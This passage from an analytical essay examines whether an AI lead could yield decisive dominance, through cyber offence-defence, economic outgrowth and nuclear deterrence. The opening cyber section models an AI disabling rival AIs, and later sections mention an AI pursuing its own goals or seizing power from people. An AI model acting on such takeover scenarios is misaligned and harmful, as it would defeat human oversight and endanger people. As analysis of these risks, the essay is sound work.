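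The model adds a test that Bostrom's argument lacks, of whether a lead is long enough. In his one-year example, the six-month lead is long enough only if the leader can disable the rival within six months plus the time the rival needs for its defence. Even after a fast takeoff, both can therefore survive if the attack is slow.

### Is attack faster than defence?

If attack is quicker than defence, the leader wins however small its lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is fairly likely, for a reason that comes from computer security. An attacker needs one flaw that the defender hasn't found and fixed. When both sides search only a little, they will rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker usually gets in, but when both search hard enough, the defender finds nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe described this pattern in 2019.

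In a small example, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them, independently.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only the attacker finds, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better tools for both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this result depends on defenders making the effort. It also depends on their fixing the flaws they find. In the model in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), new flaws keep appearing and repairs wait in a queue, and faster discovery alone does not protect the defender.

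Recent figures for real attacks look bad for defenders. According to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, which draws on two annual industry reports, the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven in 2025, while the median time organisations took to finish installing a fix rose from 32 days to 43. A tracker cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) puts the time to exploit a flaw at one day in 2026. If an attack takes 7 days and defence takes 43, the leader in the model would win even without a head start.

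These numbers describe defence by human organisations, and the exploitation times count only flaws that somebody did exploit. In a September 2026 attack on a Dutch security institute, where AI agents worked independently after the break-in, the defenders detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, began to respond 19 hours later and needed nine more hours to contain it. An AI defender might avoid most of the 19-hour delay. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes an attack system, found by Google, that already works without a human approving its steps. It compared software before and after each security fix, worked out the flaw and attacked sites that hadn't updated.

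Breaking into a network is also much easier than taking control of it. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes a campaign in which an attacker went from setting up its tools to its first real victim in under four hours, and eventually got into 395 organisations in 48 countries. It gained administrator control over the wider network at only 12 of them, about 3%. In the model, an attack has to disable the target permanently, including any copies it keeps elsewhere.

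*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing AI against AI. In 23 hacking contests, two teams each received an identical vulnerable computer and ran one attacking agent and one defending agent, all powered by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 46 teams, 25 (54%) patched at least one flaw and 13 (28%) broke into the opponent's machine, a statistically significant difference. But only 24% of teams patched a flaw while keeping their services running throughout, and only 15% did this and also kept the attacker out. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28%.

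With only 46 teams, that result can't show that attack and defence are equal. The data are compatible with attackers being ahead of the strictest measure of defence by up to 30 percentage points. Each contest lasted 15 minutes, people sometimes had to redirect the agents, and far stronger models have appeared since. The two sides also started together, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a head start. Still, attackers had no clear edge in this setting, which counts against the view, which *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) reports from earlier work, that AI agents benefit attackers more than defenders.

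Defenders can also have a lead. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that disclosures of flaws doubled without slowing the software makers' fixes. The comparison firms had other AI tools, so the study measures what the strongest model added. Repairs could still be a bottleneck for flaws that nobody has disclosed yet.

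Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several lasting advantages of defenders. They choose the layout of their networks and can monitor them, and an attacker has to get through every layer, which takes time. This delay matters most for the model, because the model requires a fast attack, and an attack that takes few resources may still be slow.

An AI trying to eliminate its rivals might attack by means other than hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attack currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that tools built for defence can shift the balance unpredictably. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* acknowledges that there are no past contests between superintelligent systems to learn from. The evidence therefore supports the view that a fast attack has the advantage over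 slow, human-run defences, but it doesn't show whether attack or defence would be faster if AI systems ran both. If its rivals were months behind, the leader could win even if defence were faster.

### Likelihood and safety

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would prefer several AIs to survive rather than one, so they recommend measures that make this more likely. Their model doesn't depend on this preference, and they say that a reader who thinks one dominant AI would be safer can reverse the recommendations.

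Having more AI projects would make one winner less likely, because it would shorten the lag and add rivals. But it would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AI, or to detect and disable such systems in time, so the philosophers doubt that more projects would be safer overall. They have similar doubts about making AI systems more varied, because a single method of giving them human values might then not work for all of them. They are more confident about making a failed attack worse for the attacker and keeping each AI unsure whether it is ahead. Automatically finding and fixing software flaws is attractive under either view of safety, because it would shorten every rival's defence time and make it harder for a hostile AI to take power from people.

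## Whether one economy could outgrow the rest

An actor could also dominate the world without attacking anyone, if its economy grew so much faster than the others that theirs became negligible by comparison. Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could do this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (August 2025). He calls the essay speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. He tentatively concludes that the leader probably could, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

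### Growth that rises with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and it would stay that way if both kept growing at the same rate.

Davidson expects the pattern to break once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. Today a rich country can buy more machines but can't quickly add workers. After full automation, it could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Together with improving technology, this would make growth *superexponential*, meaning the growth rate itself would keep rising. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

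His illustration uses an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting size, t is the time in years and k is a constant. In the invented example below, economy A starts with 60 units of output and economy B with 40, and they share nothing. With k at 0.0005, A initially grows at 3% a year.

| Year | A's output | A's growth rate | B's output | B's growth rate | A's share of the total |
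|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

Four months after year 33, A's output becomes infinite. A real economy would run into limits on energy and materials first. B follows the same curve and is 16 years and eight months behind A both at the start and when it reaches 6,000 units, so A's lead in time never changes. If A stops growing at some limit and B can still grow, B eventually catches up.

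How far the leader pulls ahead therefore depends on how many times output doubles within the lead. Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

The AI leads that evaluators measured in 2026 were much shorter. Suppose the United States and China had economies of the same size, and China began its automated growth eight months later, which was CAISI's estimate of the gap between their AI models. If output doubled every year, the American economy would grow to only 1.6 times the size of China's in those eight months. To reach 99% of their combined output in that time, it would have to double about every five weeks.

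Davidson expects the stock of machines and factories to be doubling about once a year soon after AI matches people at cognitive work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) derived a similar figure for a fully automated economy from data on American industry. Davidson thinks technology at its limits might allow doubling in weeks, but to outgrow the rest this way, the leader would have to reach that stage while still ahead.

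The equation also treats an economy's size as a measure of its technological progress, but an economy can be large because it has many people. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode from Davidson's research organisation, Forethought, raises the idea that an economy twice the size of its rival could have a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. But China's economy is about five times as large as Japan's, while its income per person is less than half of Japan's.

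### Who has more than half

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so growth should be compared between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else on its own, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He doubts that the United States could reach that share by negotiating better trade deals, because a country whose share would shrink without trade has little bargaining power.

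He finds it plausible that leading in AI would lift a country past half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US 73%. The same rise would give China two thirds. Britain is a weak precedent, because its rise took four centuries and ended far below one half. It also started at 1%, so it could grow eightfold without needing much from the rest of the world, whereas a country that starts at 25% would need a large part of the world's materials, machines and customers.

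A bloc of economies would have an easier start than a single one. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output, so the bloc would fall below half if any one of them left.

No country can make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson answers that a country with more than half of world output could cut itself off and still outgrow the rest. If every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, their shares wouldn't change, and an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon make up the loss. The leader could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to leave to get trade terms that kept it ahead.

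His example assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. But the leader could lose more than the others, who still trade with one another. If world output was 100 units before the break, and the leader's output fell from 55 units to a third of that while the others' fell from 45 to half, the leader would have 18.3 units and the others 22.5. The leader's share would then be 45%, and it could no longer outgrow them. A gradual separation would reduce this risk.

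A bloc's members might also hesitate, like Bostrom's conspirators, because a majority of the winners could later outgrow the other winners. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, since no later faction would have the same reason to split off. Within a single country, the government could stop a faction from breaking away.

### Whether followers can copy

Davidson is least sure about the diffusion of technology. A country behind the frontier can copy what others had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing how performance rose with computing power. Keeping physical products secret would be harder still, because anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart.

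The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. AI can supply thinking, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI would teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. Even if American companies owned the robots, Germany could tax what they produced.

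To prevent this, the government would have to ban sales that both sides wanted and accept that the country would be poorer in the short run. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, and thinks many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He thinks it might happen anyway if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, or if the United States and its allies expanded their controls on chip exports into a wider effort to outgrow authoritarian states. A bloc led by China could do the same.

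In the comments on the essay, Kokotajlo repeated his argument that leaks wouldn't speed up as research did. If one country's research ran 100 times as fast as normal, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart its latest product, and it would be obsolete by the time they understood it. He also expected fewer secrets to leak, because AI systems would replace the employees who know them, leaving spies with nobody to recruit.

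Davidson answered that if AI does both the inventing and the copying, copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues. He also thought that most diffusion comes from what companies sell and publish, and only a small part from spies and hackers. But the two were assuming different situations. Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader had superhuman AI, and he agreed that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if Germany, France and Brazil had it too. Davidson assumed that China was about six months behind and that companies from both countries sold AI in Europe.

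Their disagreement is easier to see in a model like the one in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. Suppose the leader makes 4 units of progress a month, the follower makes 2 through its own research, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 20 units, because 10% of 20 is 2 units, which offsets the leader's monthly lead in research. At the leader's pace, the follower is then five months behind. The table shows where the gap settles if both do research ten times as fast.

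| What happens to diffusion | Gap in progress | Time since the leader was where the follower is now |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at its old rate (Kokotajlo) | 200 units | 5 months |
| It also runs ten times as fast (Davidson) | 20 units | about two weeks |

Davidson accepted that a software explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027* would favour the leader. He estimated that a six-month lead might then give the leader about 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter, and that German companies might copy too slowly. But he expected the software explosion to reach its limits, after which Germany would have access to AI about as good as the leader's. If the build-up of robots and factories took many more years, Germany could catch up. Kokotajlo expected the build-up to overlap with the software explosion, so the leader would already have more than half of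 the output that mattered for growth.

Kokotajlo also argued that when research runs at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead is like a military lead of 50 years. This is the conversion from his 2019 essay that he withdrew in 2021. It works only if the lead is still six months long once research reaches that speed.

Davidson raised another obstacle, which doesn't depend on copying. Companies such as ASML and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC could demand a large share of the profits for cooperating with the leading AI company, or wait six months and work with the second-placed one instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could steal their data, buy them out, bribe their staff or build rival machines with the help of their suppliers. Davidson replied that these companies keep their most valuable data offline or in people's heads, and that replacing their factories would take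 many months. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage its rivals for years, so that waiting would not give companies like ASML and TSMC another AI company to work with.

### Making a lead permanent

Once a leader's growth reached the limits of technology, the others would eventually catch up, as economy B does in the example above. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources outside Earth, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the planet. A country that controlled 90% of world output for a few decades and in that time took 90% of the solar system's energy would keep its advantage after everyone had the same technology.

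Whether a country could also become dominant this way is less clear. A country with 60% of world output might be able to take only 60% of the new resources, since others would see the danger and compete for the rest. A smaller lead would be enough for dominance only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle the question.

He gives no overall probability. He calls the growth argument "pretty strong", especially for a bloc, and is "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep the United States or an American-led bloc below 90% of world output. On his view, a leader is therefore much more likely to be able to outgrow the world than to do so, because he is least certain that it would make the required effort.

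### One company against the world

A company might find the coordination easier, because it can refuse any trade that helps its rivals. But it starts with almost none of the world's machines, buildings and equipment, which Davidson values at about $400 trillion. In his example, a company gains a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before someone else catches up. Its equipment would have to double every month:

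$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

This assumes that the rest of the world's stock stays at $400 trillion and that the government lets a company build industrial power that it could turn into military power. Davidson would bet against monthly doubling soon after AI reaches human level. He expects the doubling time at that point to be about a year.

A commenter pointed out that the company could start more slowly if its doubling time kept falling. If the time halved after every three doublings, the first doubling could take about 2.4 months. Davidson also came to think that he should have started counting later, at the end of the software explosion, when the company's AI would be much better. He then tried a lead of six months, $250 billion of equipment and a doubling time that starts at one month and falls. With those figures, the company needs between ten and eleven doublings, or one about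 every 17 days on average. He found the scenario more plausible than before but would still bet against it.

Kokotajlo was more confident, putting the chance that a large population of superintelligent AI systems could develop self-replicating microscopic machines in under three months at more than 5% but less than 50%. Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. Such machines would remove the main obstacle for a company, which is how slowly physical equipment multiplies.

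### RAND's model of economic dominance

Davidson compares economies that all follow the same curve. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) instead allows the leader's advantages to fade or reinforce one another. A *decisive economic advantage* (DEA) is a situation in which economic feedback makes the leader's advantage grow until the follower can't restore the balance with its own policies. Sytsma stresses that a leader with a DEA can't necessarily force others to obey, so a DEA isn't the same as a DSA.

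The model has two blocs and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how productive each unit of work is, whether people or AI do it. The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI work each bloc uses. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and electricity for running AI, and the capital gap covers all other machines and buildings. Differences in technology, deployment and capital determine the gap in income per person. In the model, AI can do any job a person can, so a shortage of workers never holds either bloc back.

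Each gap tends to fade as the follower copies, invests and catches up, but a gap in one area can also widen a gap in another. Better technology makes AI worth using more widely, and wider use provides data and experience that improve the technology. Higher income pays for more hardware. When hardware is plentiful, a lead fades only if the technology and deployment gaps both shrink by themselves and do so quickly enough to outweigh the way they widen each other:

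β × ρ < λₓ × λ_z

Here β is how strongly deployment improves technology, and ρ is how strongly technology increases deployment. The two λ terms are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps change on their own, and both must be negative, meaning that each gap would shrink without the other. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, a "scaling wall", β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.25 a year. The product of β and ρ is 0.005, which is less than the product of the λ terms, 0.0625, so the lead disappears. In another, β and ρ are both 0.9 and the gaps shrink at 0.2 a year. The products are then 0.81 and 0.04, so the lead grows even though each gap would close on its own.

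If λₓ is positive, the technology gap widens on its own, because better AI builds better AI. This is how the model represents a software intelligence explosion that mainly benefits the leader.

A hardware shortage usually limits how far the leader can pull ahead, because it can't deploy more AI than its chips can run. But the leader's higher income also lets it buy more chips than the follower, and if it reinvests enough, the shortage becomes a barrier for the follower. Slow investment in ordinary machines and buildings delays the growth of the income gap but can't prevent it when technology and deployment keep reinforcing each other.

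### What the simulations produced

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which its advantage over the follower in technology, deployment and hardware grows for reasons outside the model. Investment is either fast or slow. This gives eight groups of 500 runs, and each run covers 20 years.

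Sytsma highlights the runs in which the leader's income per person reaches 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio in 20 years from equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. At that ratio, if the blocs had equal populations and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire output.

| Runs | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
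|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month head start, slow investment | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24-month head start, fast investment | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| Average of all eight groups | 21.1% | 28.3% | 50.6% |

The length of the head start hardly affects whether the lead fades, but it strongly affects how large the gap becomes. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-reinforcing technology. In 80 of the others, the leader's reinvestment in hardware drove the gap, and in only two did deployment and technology alone produce it. Sytsma's newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

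### How the ranges shape the results

Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the runs had a positive value. In the model, a positive λₓ always produces a growing lead, because the deployment gap always shrinks by itself. This makes the right side of the condition negative, and the left side can't be negative. The choice of range therefore guaranteed that those runs would diverge.

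The parameter ranges in the other runs also favoured divergence. Sytsma drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, but the right side of the condition cannot exceed 0.108. When λₓ is negative and hardware is plentiful, only about one draw in seven meets the condition. Leads still fade in more than half of these runs, probably because hardware shortages restrain them in runs that don't meet the condition. Sytsma describes both ranges as speculative and says these feedbacks have no empirical precedent.

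In the diverging runs that stayed below the 100-fold mark, the leader's income after 20 years was on average 1.3 times the follower's. By the figures in Davidson's essay, American income per person was about 2.7 times China's in 2022. The model counts these runs, more than a quarter of the total, as a decisive advantage, even though their average gap is smaller than the one that already exists between the two main AI powers.

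Some of the extreme gaps come largely from the head start. At the top of the range, the leader's yearly gains in technology and deployment put it about seven times ahead in both after 24 months. With fast investment, and if nothing erodes these leads, they multiply into a 55-fold income gap before any feedback takes effect. The leads that evaluators measured in 2026 were in AI models, and nobody has shown that they produce gaps anywhere near this large in a whole economy.

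The upper limit of 0.50 has the largest effect. Sytsma derived it from Eth and Davidson's work on the software explosion. AI software improves at a rate of about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, and automated research might make that four times as fast, which adds three times 1.4. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after the follower has copied what it can:

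0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. He assumes for simplicity that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a twentieth did, the result would be about 0.10. The share depends on how much a follower can copy, which Davidson and Kokotajlo couldn't settle.

RAND's published counts can be used to estimate roughly how the results would change if the upper limit on λₓ were lowered to 0.10. This recalculation is not a RAND result. Half of the 4,000 runs would remain. About 1,500 of these have a negative λₓ, and 82 of them reached a 100-fold gap. The other 500 have a λₓ between 0 and 0.10. Across the whole positive range, 78% of runs reached a 100-fold gap, and a smaller λₓ can only make that less likely, so at most about 388 of the 500 would reach one. In total, at most about 470 of the 2,000 remaining runs, or 24%, would reach a 100-fold gap.

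| Upper limit of λₓ | Runs with self-reinforcing technology | Lead fades | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (RAND) | 62.5% | 21% | 51% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 31% | at most 38% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 42% | at most 24% |
| 0 | none | 56% | about 5% |

A limit of 0.10 is no better supported than 0.50. But the headline share can fall by half or more when one uncertain assumption changes, so it is weak evidence of how likely economic dominance is. The last row is more informative. Without self-reinforcing technology, a 100-fold gap appeared in only about one run in twenty, even with strong feedbacks between deployment and technology.

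The calculation behind the upper limit also has a units problem. It gives how much the logarithmic gap would grow each year, but in the model λₓ multiplies the size of the gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the gap in the model widens faster than the estimate implies, and it keeps doing so for 20 years, though a real software explosion would presumably reach its limits much sooner. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

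There is some evidence about deployment, but not about whether it feeds back into technology. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared each country's use of Claude with its population. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as its population would predict and Canada 2.9 times as much, while India used it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2 times. If AI makes its users more productive, this uneven use could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. But the data cover only one American company's product, so they are a poor guide to the gap between the United States and China.

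### Acting against the leader

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting when the leader's income reached five times its own. One policy, *full-stack denial*, restricts the leader's access to chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into more hardware. The other, *ecosystem containment*, uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar barriers to limit how widely the leader can deploy its AI in other countries. The table shows how often the strongest version of each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

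| Policy | Runs with self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

When full-stack denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years in runs with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years in runs without it. Acting early helped. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted while the gap was still small. Sytsma concludes that an early, weaker policy tends to do more than a late, stronger one.

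The 12% follows largely from how strong Sytsma made the policy. Strong denial lowers λₓ by 0.06, which removes the self-reinforcement only if λₓ started below 0.06, as it does in 12% of the positive range. A policy that had a larger effect on AI research would do better, so the result doesn't show that a software explosion is hard to stop in general. The 93% is based on only about 80 runs.

The model also leaves out how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person would impose such controls. Export controls work when the country that imposes them makes something the target can't do without, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. A follower with no such product would have to persuade other countries to join in, but the model includes only the leader and the follower.

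The two blocs in Sytsma's model have no allies, neutral countries or trade in goods, and they can't go to war or lose control of their AI systems. Including any of these could change the outcome. Companies in third countries might side with the follower, as Davidson suggests ASML and TSMC could, or a leader's AI might pursue goals of its own, in which case the bloc that grew fastest wouldn't be the one in control. Sytsma says the results describe how the feedbacks behave and aren't calibrated forecasts, so neither the 51% nor the recalculated 24% is a probability that one economy will outgrow the rest.

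## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

Economic dominance would not by itself let the leader in AI control a country that has nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, yet they can rarely make its government do anything it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who wrote an article on AI and nuclear weapons with Nikita Lalwani, gave this example in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

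*Nuclear deterrence* works by threatening an attacker with retaliation. It depends on a *second-strike capability*, which a country has if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack to devastate the attacker. A leader in AI could not conquer such a country without suffering damage it would find unacceptable, so it would not have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). To gain a DSA by force, it would have to remove the second-strike capability of every nuclear power that might resist.

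### Aschenbrenner's claim

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the leader in superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. He begins with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition defeated a huge Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and the Iraqis 20,000 to 50,000. He attributes the victory to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects that superintelligent AI could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

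This resembles the conversion Kokotajlo used in 2019 and later withdrew. It has the same weakness, because a lead may shrink in clock time once research speeds up. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months might separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable systems. Otherwise he speaks of a lead of a couple of years. In either case he thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. In his account, better sensors and analysis would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage weapons, and masses of cheap interceptors would stop any remaining missiles.

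Some of these methods, such as hacking and better analysis of data the leader already collects, could improve within months. Others, such as building millions of drones or thousands of interceptors for each missile, would need factories. If the leader's stock of machines doubled once a year, as Davidson expects soon after AI reaches human level, it would grow by only about 40% during a six-month lead. The claim about months therefore depends mostly on what better software could do with the weapons and sensors the leader already has.

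### What a disarming strike requires

Lalwani describes three ways an AI leader could remove a rival's second-strike capability, each with its own obstacles. The leader could destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop the retaliation.

| What the leader has to overcome | Why it is hard |
|---|---|
| Submarines | They are quiet, the ocean is vast and noisy, and one can carry as many as 200 warheads |
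| Mobile launchers | They move between hiding places deep inside the rival's territory, and the rival can add decoys |
| Command systems | Networks have backups, and some bunkers lie 700 metres underground |
| Missiles already in flight | They can arrive in under 30 minutes, and decoys cost less than interceptors |

Destroying a country's command system may not prevent nuclear retaliation, because some countries have prepared to strike back without it. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

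The leader also has to succeed everywhere at the same time. Suppose a rival has 100 separate targets, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each one. As with attacks on several AI rivals, the successes would probably be linked. That would improve the odds of destroying them all, but a single unnoticed flaw could then make the whole attack fail.

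The leader could not test the attack in full. To be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99.99%, it would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and even one trial against a real target could start a war. It could rehearse parts of the attack, for instance by following submarines in peacetime or practising cyberattacks on a replica of the rival's network, but the replica would be only as accurate as the leader's knowledge of a closely guarded system. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it firmly enough to attack.

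The political scientist James Fearon similarly argues in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI would not provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. He reasons that the task is too complex, nobody can test it, and the defender has too many ways to respond.

How close to perfect the attack has to be is a political question. Suppose 20 warheads survive and the leader's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each. On average two get through, and the chance of stopping all 20 is about 12%. Many academic theorists think the prospect of two warheads getting through would deter anyone. Another school, which has long influenced American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On this view, AI that greatly reduced the damage could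 make a leader bolder even though it would still not be safe.

### How quickly the defender adapts

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect threatened states to respond, often cheaply. These states can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive their launchers faster, and none of this requires AI as good as the leader's. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, but it was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible.

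Winter-Levy thinks the most important question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals adapt. If it does, there could be dangerous periods in which one side is exposed. Rivals would see the leader building huge missile defences and have time to react, but they might not notice that it had become much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected. Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". Even then, Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect the leader's own institutions to slow it down, because armed forces would need time to test new methods and change their plans.

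Against the sceptics, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has lasted because protecting a nuclear force is cheaper than threatening one. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors loses the spending race. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth. If only the leader had this saving, it could outspend a rival's efforts to protect its weapons.

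His figures make the reversal look harder than that. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which only equals the price of the missile. In his example of a clear reversal, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold saving. The two rocket companies he examines spend 31–51% of their budgets on production. If AI made all their research and administration free but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale points out that production also includes engineering work, and that many components are expensive mainly because of the research behind them, so the saving could be larger. But a rival a few months behind in AI would soon have much the same saving, while satellites and interceptors take years to build.

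### Today's rivals and rivals one step behind

Comparing an AI leader with a rival that has today's technology can be misleading. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. They doubt an assumption that people who expect a DSA seem to make, that at some level AI gives its owner dominance over everyone with weaker AI, even those only one level below. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country that had stopped at level 15 but not one at level 29.

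In that case the leader needs a wide gap, and how wide a gap it gets depends on how fast it climbs. If dominance takes a gap of 15 levels and the rival stays four months behind, the leader has to climb a level about every eight days. At one level a month, it would be only four levels ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a leader could keep such a gap. On a common five-level scale of computer security, they place AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would reliably keep out the most capable states. A rival that stole the leader's model would catch up at once if it had the skill and chips to use it.

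The best reply is that the steps may become large, since a software intelligence explosion could pass through many levels in a few months. A step that is small in general ability could also have large effects, for example if one generation found a way to track submarines that the previous one had missed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion might produce a big gap, but answer that it would also make people more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. That is a good reason to doubt that a state would end up dominant, but it doesn't rule out a single dominant actor, since the AI itself could be that actor.

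### How fear of a DSA changes what rivals do

A lagging state has to act on what it believes about the leader. In the same collection as Fearon's essay, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write that America's rivals might be unsure whether a DSA is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, or whether it would use one against them.

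An invented example shows how these beliefs combine. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a DSA is possible, an 80% chance that its rival would then get one first, and a 60% chance that the rival would use it to destroy the government's country. Its estimate of the danger is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24

Suppose too that an attack on the rival's AI programme would end this danger but carry a 10% chance of an equally disastrous nuclear war. Attacking then looks safer than waiting. If the three estimates were 20%, 50% and 30%, the danger would be 3%, and waiting would look safer. The calculation depends only on what a government believes, so a government could attack to prevent a DSA that nobody could have obtained.

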